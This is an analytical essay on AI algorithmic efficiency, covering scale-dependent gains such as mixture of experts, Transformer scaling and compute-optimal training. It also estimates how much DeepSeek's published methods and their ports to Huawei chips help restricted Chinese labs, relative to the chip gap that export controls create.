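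Gundlach's team wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that earlier statistical work had implied. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
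| The AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original sinusoidal kind | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

When the team reverted four components of a modern Transformer at once, the components' separately measured gains implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. For the path from LSTM to modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers suspect that removing one part from a finished design does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit. The measurements are also imprecise. Reading the gains from individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the 1.33 to 2.7 and the 7.9 to 5.9.

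Published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers bring the total at this scale to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000. The team therefore trained Transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters to see whether the gains grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap was about 77-fold on the fitted curves. The curves for the modern and early Transformers had almost the same slope, as did those for Transformers trained with the two optimizers, so those gains look constant across scales.

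The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. OpenAI's 2020 Kaplan rule put most additional compute into parameters, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule split it about equally. By the MIT team's formula, using the Kaplan rule wastes almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP, but a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary, and a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 18 times as much. These are calculations from published scaling laws, and nobody knows how many developers followed the Kaplan rule.

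Multiplying the pieces at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget the team took as typical of notable models in 2023, gives:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The team attributes 88 percent of the progress to the two scale-dependent changes, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. Together the two changes give a gain of about 1,300-fold (352 × 3.7), and ln(1,300) is 88 percent of ln(3,360). With 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of progress could amount to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware.

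The 3,360 estimate depends on a long extrapolation. With 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule of six, so the curves extend to about 65,000 times the compute of that run. When the researchers widened or narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25 percent, holding the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in each case. A poorly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the gap, and the team acknowledged that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well.

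Very little of this applies directly to a laboratory deciding whether to adopt V3's methods, because every serious developer had switched to Transformers and to roughly balanced budgets before 2024. The paper similarly shows that measured gains depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but its gain over a dense Transformer stays constant at twofold. The paper shows that gains can depend strongly on scale, but it does not show that the gains from the newest published methods do.

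### Tests on nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether export controls could stop algorithmic progress. They sorted improvements into "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs. They tested some of each on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2, at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and measured the gain as the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the altered model needed.

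| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of the chip's memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (a smaller KV cache) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
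| Sparse attention (each token attends to fewer others) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The 3.48-fold result is the basis for the paper's claim that a laboratory could keep improving with its compute frozen. But the combined gain almost halved when the model doubled in size, which counts against the idea that these methods work equally well at every scale. Cutting the runs short may explain some of this, since the full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 steps to converge. All three methods were also standard well before V3, so a laboratory in 2024 could not gain from them again.

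The evidence on the compute-dependent class is thinner. The team lacked the budget to test mixture of experts, and estimated its gain and the Transformer's from other people's papers. The two methods they did test went from harmful to roughly neutral at the larger size, which fits the theory but does not show a benefit at scale. The published losses at that size also conflict with the reported gains. Both methods reached a lower final loss than the baseline (3.535 for multi-query attention and 3.418 for sparse attention, against 3.542), which by the paper's definition should give each a gain of at least 1.

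FlashAttention's gain also depends on the unit. The gain is about 1x in steps, because FlashAttention doesn't change the FLOP count. But it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, which are gains of 1.3x and 1.5x in GPU-hours.

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that chip controls can slow progress but cannot prevent all of it. They expected the controls to have some effect because the largest gains in their survey (20 to 50 times for the Transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts) came from advances that need large runs. Josephson, a member of the team, estimated in the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that perhaps 99 percent of all historical gains depended on compute.

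### Mixture of experts gains more in larger runs

Mixture of experts has the largest multiplier of V3's methods, so how its gain changes with scale matters most. The MIT team assumed a constant factor of 2, taken from earlier papers. Larger studies have since found that the gain rises with compute.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. For each design they measured how much more compute a dense model needed to reach the same loss. The gain grew as a power law in the training budget, and it also grew as the model activated a smaller share of its experts for each token. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates 3.1 percent of its experts. (They count only the forward pass, so their 10^22 is about 3 × 10^22 by the rule of six.)

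The team tested the prediction by training a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and used about a seventh of the computation. This is only one pair of models, and the company was about to build its next series on this design, but the team made the prediction before training the pair.

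Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion from more than 280 smaller experiments. Their paper also explains why a 2022 study had found that the advantage fades as models grow. That study kept the amount of training text fixed. A mixture of experts makes better use of additional text, so its advantage returns when the developer increases the text along with the model.

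The size of the effect is still uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the sevenfold estimate at 10^22 FLOP and another paper's 20-fold estimate at 10^20 FLOP, which cannot both be right for the same kind of model. The essay also quotes an earlier version of the MIT paper, whose totals the researchers have since revised. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent. Under those conditions, the gain would be the same at every budget.

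FLOP counts leave out memory limits. A mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts in memory, including those a given token does not use. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' calculations for a training budget of 10^24 FLOP, a dense model is best if the finished model must run on one 80-gigabyte H100, while 16 experts are best if it can run on a server with eight. A lab that wants to serve its model on very few chips may therefore gain nothing from the method with the largest multiplier.

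### Where a restricted laboratory sits on the curve

These results support two opposing views of efficiency research. One is that it favours whoever has the most chips, because the best methods help most in the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues take this view, and add that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress itself. The other is that efficiency gives restricted laboratories a way around the limits, with V3 as the example.

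Better software can help a restricted laboratory and still widen the gap between it and a rival with more chips. On the MIT curves, ten times the compute brings an LSTM 14 percent closer to the floor and an early Transformer 19 percent closer. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips does better with the Transformer at any budget above the very smallest. But if both laboratories switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the difference between their models grows.

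How much of the gain a restricted lab loses depends on the size of its compute budget. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 250 times the budget at which the MIT team calculated its 3,360-fold total. Even 750 H100s, about the most that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the November 2026 rule requires a licence, could do 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days at the speed of V3's training. If the fitted slopes held that far, cutting the budget from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP would reduce the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about a quarter. For a university with 10^20 FLOP, the gain would be 30 times smaller than at V3's budget.

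A lab training at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP therefore gets most of the gains from scale-dependent methods. It loses far more from having fewer chips than from the lower multiplier. Its disadvantage is larger against a competitor training at 10^26 FLOP, where the same slopes would give a multiplier three times V3's.

Some gains also shrink as compute grows, which helps smaller laboratories. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, reports that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but that, with enough compute, it is best to remove nothing. Much less is known about the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning. Forethought thinks they probably depend on scale, since there is nothing to reward in training when a model almost never solves a problem, but it found no study that measures them as a function of compute.

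### Finding improvements with fewer chips

Scarce compute also slows a laboratory's discovery of its own methods, because experiments take most of its research chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and similar estimates for Chinese companies.

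Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that if a laboratory keeps the same researchers but has five times less compute, its algorithmic progress becomes about two times slower. He assumed that the speed of research follows a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

speed ∝ labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Having a fifth as much compute then slows research by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2. An exponent of 0.43, which he derived from a survey behind the forecast *AI 2027*, gives 2.0. If AI systems did all the research, fewer chips would also mean fewer AI researchers. He assumed an exponent of 0.25 for the number of parallel researchers, which raises the slowdown to 5^0.75, or 3.3. He rounded this up to 3.5 because he expected experiments to matter more in that case.

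If a laboratory's efficiency would have grown threefold a year, halving the speed of its research cuts that growth to 1.7-fold. After two years its efficiency has grown threefold instead of ninefold, assuming that it has to find every improvement itself.

The exponents are the weak point. A Cobb–Douglas function assumes that researchers can replace missing chips with more thought at a steady rate. If every idea needed a fixed amount of testing, five times less compute could make progress five times slower. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other was inconclusive. Under their assumptions, each input's exponent equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute made up the rest, the exponent would be two-thirds and progress would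 be 2.9 times slower. That method suits a company that can buy chips freely, but a restricted laboratory's spending is a poor guide to what another chip would be worth to it.

Scale dependence makes the problem worse, because a small test can hide a method's value. Anyone who had judged multi-query attention by the 50-million-parameter nanoGPT would have dropped it. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford large ones. Josephson replied that the "small" experiments of leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. DeepSeek could also run experiments of that size, but the university teams behind much of the evidence on scale dependence could not. At V3's training speed, 256 of DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do 5 × 10^22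 FLOP in a week, which is enough to see the advantage that Tian and colleagues measured.

#### Could AI research make up for missing chips?

AI systems that improve AI software could in principle let progress speed up on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues found that this speedup would sustain itself if the product of three quantities exceeded 1: how much efficiency rises with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with efficiency. They put the first at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index. On these estimates, the speedup sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

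The researchers estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using its models, over a period in which those models gained 16 points, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high but that the effect is getting stronger, and they call the calculation very rough. For now, it suggests that a lab cannot count on automated research to replace the chips it lacks.

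In an appendix, they consider the possibility that better algorithms only work with more compute. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so better algorithms always help. In their extreme alternative, capability equals min(A, T) × T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. Under this alternative, a lab that could never get more chips would eventually stop improving.

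But they also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because their budgets kept growing, which gave them little reason to look for others. A laboratory facing a long shortage would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic groups already do. DeepSeek adapted its software to a bandwidth shortage by limiting each token to four servers. It is untested whether a laboratory could similarly adapt to a shortage of processing power, since DeepSeek's V3 was trained at a scale where the large-run methods already worked.

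## How much publication adds, with a worked estimate

Most laboratories use both their own improvements and published ones. If DeepSeek had kept V3's methods secret, other Chinese companies would have learned some of them by hiring its engineers and worked out others on their own. The value of publication is therefore the value of getting the methods sooner, which is usually smaller than the full gain from the methods.

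### The value of a head start

If algorithmic efficiency grows r-fold a year, and publication brings new methods to a laboratory L months sooner than it would otherwise have them, then publication multiplies its effective compute by at most:

r^(L/12)

| Head start | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 |

A laboratory that always gets methods six months early stays 1.7 times ahead of where it would otherwise be, so the gain does not grow over time. If everyone stopped publishing, the laboratory would wait about six months for the next methods to arrive by slower routes and lose this advantage.

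The formula applies to smooth progress, not to a single method that brings a large gain. If such a method doubles efficiency and the laboratory would have found it six months later, publication doubles the laboratory's effective compute for those six months and adds nothing afterwards.

Nobody has measured L directly, but it can be estimated indirectly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observed that leading developers had stopped publishing their advances, which now spread mainly through leaks, parallel invention and employees changing jobs. The time Chinese companies take to match American ones is therefore a rough measure of how long methods take to spread without publication.

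DeepSeek's own paper on its 2026 model, *DeepSeek-V4*, put the model three to six months behind the best closed ones. Huxiu's analysis of the Chinese industry, *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), put the gap at six to twelve months. In January 2025, Hampton's *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* cited experts who thought China could be as little as 18 months behind.

These lags are imperfect estimates of L. Chinese companies are behind partly because they have fewer chips, which makes the lag longer than the time methods take to spread. Distillation from American models shortens the lag. According to Huxiu, some people in the industry think the gap has widened recently because American companies hide their models' chains of reasoning, which makes distillation harder.

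Methods probably spread faster between Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's article on V4 relayed a report that DeepSeek had lost core contributors to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, among others. A rival that hires the people who built a system can learn its methods from them without waiting for the paper.

### How much other laboratories adopt

A lab gains only from the methods it uses. If it captures a share *a* of the head start, the gain falls to r^(aL/12). With r = 3, L = 6 and *a* = 0.75, the effective head start is 4.5 months and the gain is about 1.5.

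The best evidence on adoption measures interest in open software, not how well the software works once installed. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a public code repository to change it. Around major American policy decisions, weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers (about one extra fork every seven weeks) and by 0.012 among American developers (about one every 83 weeks).

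The team also found that Chinese research shifted towards compression, faster serving and more efficient fine-tuning after the 2022 controls. Both patterns fit the idea that chip shortages push developers towards efficiency software. But the data show only that the changes coincided with the policy decisions. Forks also don't establish use, because some may come from students who never run the code.

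Chinese laboratories also use software from the United States, as Tencent did with DeepSpeed. Jin and colleagues cite vLLM, which multiplies serving throughput by two to four at a similar response speed. So DeepSeek's releases are only part of the published software that a restricted laboratory uses.

*a* is below 1 for several reasons. Lambert thought only three to five other labs had implemented many of DeepSeek's optimizations well, and the LMSYS team that reproduced DeepSeek's serving speed had help from Nvidia's engineers. Labs can benefit from some methods, such as V4's compressed attention, only after training a new model.

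### Moving the code to Huawei's chips

Designs such as mixture of experts and multi-token prediction work on any chip. But libraries such as FlashMLA and DeepEP are written largely for Nvidia's processors, so a lab that uses Huawei's Ascend chips needs new versions of them.

DeepSeek published Ascend versions on 30 September 2026, 19 months after the Nvidia originals. The matrix library, DeepGEMM-Ascend, has the same programming interfaces as the Nvidia version, so developers can keep much of their existing code, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek also writes much of its low-level code in TileLang, a language that compiles to both Nvidia and Ascend chips. TileLang is an independent project that predates the release, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026).

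The published speeds are high. DeepSeek says DeepGEMM-Ascend reached 99.8 percent of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical 16-bit speed under some conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). The communication library, DeepEP-Ascend, sent tokens to experts at 375 gigabytes per second per chip with the experts spread over eight chips. Huxiu reported that with 128 chips, sending was about 15 percent slower and returning the results slowed from 347 to 278 gigabytes per second.

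Even the slowest of these rates is several times what an H800 got over InfiniBand. Ascend's weakness is arithmetic speed, since by Huxiu's figures the 950DT does 10^15 8-bit operations per second, about half the H800's peak and 22 percent of the B200's. Software that hides communication delays therefore saves less time on an Ascend 950 than on an H800, and methods that reduce the number of operations help more.

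Few labs can use the ports so far. DeepSeek ran its benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that it has not distributed publicly, and TechRadar noted that both libraries need the Ascend 950 series. They don't help on the older 910B and 910C. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had about 1.25 million of those two chips.

Training on thousands of Ascend chips is a harder test than any benchmark of a single library. Huxiu cited about 41 percent utilization for a 718-billion-parameter Pangu model on a cluster of about 10,000 older Ascend chips, close to the 39 percent that DeepSeek measured for V3. But failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Huawei claims 300 hours between failures for 1,000 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 16,000 would fail about every 19 hours, so engineers would need good tools for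 restarting training from saved progress.

DeepSeek has struggled with this move before. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and 36Kr both attributed a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek now plans to start pre-training a leading model on the 950DT as early as the end of 2026, according to Huxiu, citing The Information, and the full results may not be clear until 2028. Huawei says its chips did part of V4-Flash's training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a bolder claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

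Serving has moved faster. In December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that over two hours the system handled requests averaging 98,000 input tokens and generated about 138 tokens per second for each. Most of the input came from the cache, so a service with less repetitive prompts would run slower.

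For a laboratory using Ascend chips, the 19-month wait was probably longer than any head start it had. It could use DeepSeek's designs at once, but during the wait it had to write its own low-level code or do without. A laboratory with H800s did not have this problem, because DeepSeek wrote the original code for that chip.

### Relative and absolute position

DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its licence lets anyone use it, including American companies. Software that restricted laboratories and their rivals both adopt makes the restricted laboratories more capable without necessarily narrowing the gap between them.

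Pilz and colleagues describe this with two linked functions. A developer's money buys a compute budget, at a rate set by the price of hardware, and algorithms turn that budget into performance. When either improves, two things happen:

- Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
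- Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

If everyone gets the improvement, the biggest spenders reach each new capability first and smaller developers follow. Export controls reduce how much compute a Chinese company's money buys, while published software improves only how much capability the company gets from that compute.

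The effect of publishing efficiency software depends heavily on who adopts it. Suppose an American laboratory has ten times the compute of a restricted one, neither buys more chips, and efficiency triples each year. The restricted laboratory reaches each capability 25 months later, because efficiency takes that long to grow tenfold. Now suppose someone publishes a method that doubles efficiency.

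| Who gains from the method | Ratio of effective compute | Lag of the restricted laboratory | Change in the date it reaches a given capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 25 months | none |
| Both | 10 | 25 months | 7.6 months earlier |
| Only the restricted laboratory | 5 | 18 months | 7.6 months earlier |

The last row describes a method that the American laboratory had already found and kept secret. Parts of V3 may fit this case, since the Epoch AI post quoted earlier put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. The ratio also changes when software makes up for a limitation found only in restricted chips, such as the H800's slower links.

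Publication can also help American companies more than it helps DeepSeek. DeepSeek's publications reach those companies, while most of what they discover doesn't reach DeepSeek. Methods that help more in larger runs also favour whoever has more chips.

The 7.6-month estimate is for a laboratory whose stock of chips stays fixed. If its compute also doubled each year, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and by the same method the date would come forward by only 4.6 months.

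Pilz and colleagues describe one case in which the smaller developer does catch up. Where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, the leader cannot improve any further once it reaches that ceiling. No such ceiling is yet apparent for general-purpose language models.

### When cheaper serving attracts more use

Faster serving frees chips only if use grows by less than throughput. If software multiplies throughput by *t*, the cost of a token falls by the same factor, and the number of tokens used rises by a factor of t^ε, where ε is the elasticity, or how strongly use responds to price. The number of chips needed then changes by a factor of t^(ε − 1).

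Take a laboratory that uses 4,000 of its 10,000 chips for serving and doubles its throughput.

| Elasticity | Chips needed for serving | Chips freed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra use) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,828 | 1,172 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5,657 | −1,657 |

At an elasticity above 1, better software leaves fewer chips for research unless the laboratory limits its users. (It earns more from them, but under export controls it can't easily turn the money into chips.)

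No one has measured this elasticity well for AI services, but demand for chips has stayed strong as software has improved. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to SemiAnalysis data published by Huxiu, rents for Nvidia's B200 rose almost 15 percent in one week of October 2026. Neither figure isolates the effect of cheaper serving, because better models also attract users.

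### An estimate for 10,000 H800s

This section estimates how much DeepSeek's published methods multiply the training and research compute of a hypothetical Chinese laboratory in early 2025. The laboratory has 10,000 H800s, with 4,000 serving users and 6,000 doing training and research. ChinaTalk put total H800 sales to China at about 116,000, so the laboratory has about 9 percent of them.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
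|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization (operations per chip-hour) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Fewer operations | 1.05 | 1.4 | 7 |
| Chips freed from serving | 0 | 1,172 | 3,200 |
| Head start from publication | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of the head start captured | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

For utilization, the low value is roughly what the Piper tests found on small models. The central value equals either the upper estimate for overlapping communication with computation in V3, or a smaller gain from overlap plus a modest one from 8-bit arithmetic. The high value combines all three of V3's main communication measures.

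The estimated gain from using fewer operations depends on the laboratory's previous model. A company that already used a design like DeepSeek-V2's would gain only a few percent from multi-token prediction and load balancing. The central case is a company like Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters against V3's 37 billion, a ratio of 1.4. The high case is a laboratory that still trained dense models, for which Tian and colleagues measured a gain of about 7 from switching to mixture-of-experts models.

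In the low case for serving, the assumption is that extra use absorbs the whole saving. In the central case, throughput doubles and use responds with an elasticity of 0.5. In the high case, throughput rises fivefold, as in LMSYS's best test, and use doesn't change.

#### Combining the inputs

Multiplying all the high values would count some gains twice. Much of the utilization software keeps expert traffic in mixture-of-experts models from slowing training, and dense models have no such traffic. An H800 training V3 did about as many operations per hour as an H100 training Llama 405B, so a lab that switches from dense models gains a factor of 7 from fewer operations and roughly nothing from utilization. The high case uses 7 × 1 rather than 7 × 2.2.

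Freed chips are a separate resource, so they multiply the rest. In the central case:

1.5 × 1.4 × (7,172 / 6,000) ≈ 2.5

The 2.5 is the gain from the methods over the laboratory's old software, and the head start limits how much of that gain can be attributed to publication. The two are not multiplied together because they concern the same methods. At r = 3, the central limit is 3^(0.75 × 6/12), or 1.5.

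| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the methods | 1.2 | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| Gain from their publication | 1.15 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Extra H800s needed to do without the methods | 900 | 9,100 | 58,400 |
| Extra H800s needed to do without publication | 900 | 3,100 | 12,000 |

In the central case, the methods were worth about 9,100 extra H800s in training and research. Publication accounted for about 3,100 of these, because the laboratory would soon have had most of the gain without it. Renting 3,100 H800s at DeepSeek's usual rate of $2 an hour would cost $54 million a year, assuming a supplier could rent them to the laboratory.

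The rate of 3 counts only savings in FLOP. Amodei's broader rate of 4 would raise the central publication gain from 1.5 to 1.7.

#### What drives the spread

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from the methods (central 2.5)** | | |
| Fewer operations, 1.05 to 7 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| Utilization, 1.1 to 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
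| Chips freed, 0 to 3,200 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| **Gain from publication (central 1.5)** | | |
| Yearly efficiency growth, 2 to 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Head start, 3 to 12 months | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Share captured, 0.5 to 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The gain from the methods depends mostly on whether the laboratory had already moved to a mixture of experts, which an outsider can often learn from its published models. The gain from publication depends about equally on the rate of algorithmic progress and the length of the head start, both of which are much harder to estimate. In the extreme case of tenfold annual growth and a fully captured twelve-month head start, the publication gain would rise to a factor of 10, almost as large as the high-case gain from the methods.

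The estimate leaves out the research compute a laboratory saves by not repeating DeepSeek's experiments, and that saving could be large. It also assumes the laboratory can apply the methods to all its training and research, but small experiments gain less from communication software because they don't need a model's experts spread over dozens of chips.

### The gap per chip

An H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best unrestricted chip outperforms the best chip exportable under the 2022 rules by a factor of 3.54. Software that multiplies effective training compute by 2.5 would close most of that gap, but a multiplier of 1.5 would close much less. With the smaller multiplier, an American laboratory with the same number of B300s and no access to the published methods would still have 2.4 times as much effective compute. American laboratories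 do have those methods or their own equivalents, so the real gap is closer to 3.54 than to 2.4.

Under the 2025 rules, which left the H20 as Nvidia's best exportable chip, the gap was 23.6. The high estimate of 10.7, which applies only if a lab starts from dense models, would have covered less than half of that gap.

A company that pays for its hardware can also sensibly compare chips by peak speed per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300 gives 5.16 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as the H20 but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. So the approval of the H200 in December 2025 halved the gap per dollar, without any change in software.

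### The gap between countries

The number of chips matters more than the speed of each one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 7 times China's share of about 10 percent, which includes chips that China makes itself.

ChinaTalk reached a similar share by adding up every source of chips it could find. It measured the chips in H100 equivalents, based on peak 8-bit speed.

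| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That comparison uses a world total of 20 million, Epoch AI's count for the leading chip designers. China's share is 9 percent without remote access, close to Epoch AI's 10 percent, and 14 percent with it. If American companies could use all the rest, they would have about 6 times as much compute as Chinese companies, or between 3 and 10 times across ChinaTalk's range. A second ChinaTalk analyst also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, based on how much compute Chinese models need instead of on chip supplies.

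The amount of smuggled compute is one of the least certain numbers here. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 when American prosecutors' allegations about a single $2.6 billion scheme became public.

If published software made each of China's 2.8 million H100 equivalents 1.5 times as productive, the central estimate, the country would gain the equivalent of 1.4 million more H100s. That is an upper limit. If the Chinese-made chips gained nothing, because ported code is new or missing, the figure would be about 1 million. For comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200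 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so published software is worth perhaps a third to a half of that sale.

Applying the same 1.5 multiplier to the other 17 million H100 equivalents would add nearly 9 million. The ratio would stay the same, but the absolute difference would grow.

According to available estimates, Chinese laboratories are behind their American rivals in methods, but they would need to be ahead for software alone to offset a sevenfold gap in chips. They would need a lead of 22 months if software efficiency grows threefold a year, or 10 months if it grows tenfold.

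The hardware gap is also likely to widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

National totals are still a poor guide to any one company's position. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the leading laboratories. A Chinese company that concentrated its country's chips on one model could narrow the gap for that model, but would leave less compute for everyone else's.

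### Two readings of the export controls

In *Whack-a-Chip*, subtitled "The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls", Gupta and colleagues argue that better software makes older and weaker hardware steadily more useful, so any threshold based on chip performance goes out of date. When regulators bar one chip, Nvidia designs another just under the limit and Chinese laboratories learn to train on it. Gupta and colleagues want the American government instead to identify the dangerous uses of AI, write benchmarks for them and train models on restricted hardware to see what is possible. They doubt that the government could control the software itself, partly because an American appeals court has treated code as protected speech.

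Tencent's training of Hunyuan-Large on H20s supports part of this argument. It shows that a Chinese company could build a strong open model on chips that complied with the rules, but not how many chips Tencent needed. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak arithmetic speed is about 15 percent of the H100's, so Tencent probably needed several times as many chips as a company using H100s would need. The controls may have raised the cost of the model without preventing it.

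Del Sozzo and colleagues are sceptical of controls for a different reason. They see little evidence that controls create lasting gaps, because controls encourage the target to develop alternatives. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery, which failed to stop the United States and continental Europe from building their own industries.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from V3. He argued in his essay that companies spend the savings from efficiency on training better models instead of pocketing them, because more capable systems are so valuable. If that is right, efficiency makes each chip more valuable, and denying a country chips sets it back further than before. A laboratory whose software has become 2.5 times more efficient loses 2.5 times as much effective compute for every chip it cannot buy.

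Work by Pilz, Brown and Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, supports the same view in general terms. In their model, large investors keep their lead when everyone becomes more efficient, and they widen it if they also raise their spending faster. The model does not address export controls. It treats compute as a main determinant of capability, though the leaders' advantage shrinks if returns to compute diminish quickly. It also gives less reason for optimism about the long run than Amodei's essay, since it implies that any given capability will eventually spread to developers with small budgets.

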